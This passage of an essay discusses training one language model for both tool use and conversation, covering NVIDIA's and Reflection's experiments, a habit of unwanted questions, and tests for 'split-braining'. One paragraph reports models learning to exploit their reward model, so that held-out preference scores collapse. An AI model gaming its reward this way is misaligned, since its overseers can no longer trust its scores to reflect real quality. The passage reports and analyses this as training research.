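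NVIDIA's training of its instruction-following specialist also fits this reading. The rewards were mostly checkable, and the team added human-feedback data to keep the model from overfitting to its training tasks and to preserve the quality of its answers. The team evidently didn't expect checkable rewards alone to do this.

Supporters of the opposite reading can point to Beam's unwanted questions. The alignment specialist was being trained on conversation and tool use at the same time, and the habit spread anyway. More conversation data of the same kind might not have helped, because the existing preference reward didn't penalise the questions enough, so Reflection had to change the reward. The interference was real, but it wasn't an unavoidable trade-off, since a better reward reduced the problem.

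Preference scores can also fall during a long run for reasons unrelated to tools. With Reflection's first recipe for conversational training, scores on its held-out preference test peaked early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward model. NVIDIA found that larger models were better at exploiting reward models, so it built a larger reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Anyone who saw only the final scores of a mixed run might blame tool training for a drop caused by a weak reward model.

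### Prompts that call for both skills

A combined model could pass every tool benchmark and every chat benchmark and still fail the person who wants a quiet table. It might recognise tool tasks by their appearance and respond as the tool specialist would, with a correct call and a curt message, and write polite replies only when a prompt looks like conversation. Reflection calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts.

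The models still reasoned well, but their conversational behaviour was less reliable. They sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment specialist would. The test used reasoning problems, not tool calls, but a booking request also combines two tasks, making a correct call and writing a good message. Adding more tool prompts and more chat prompts might not help, since the model wouldn't learn from either kind how to write a good message after a correct call.
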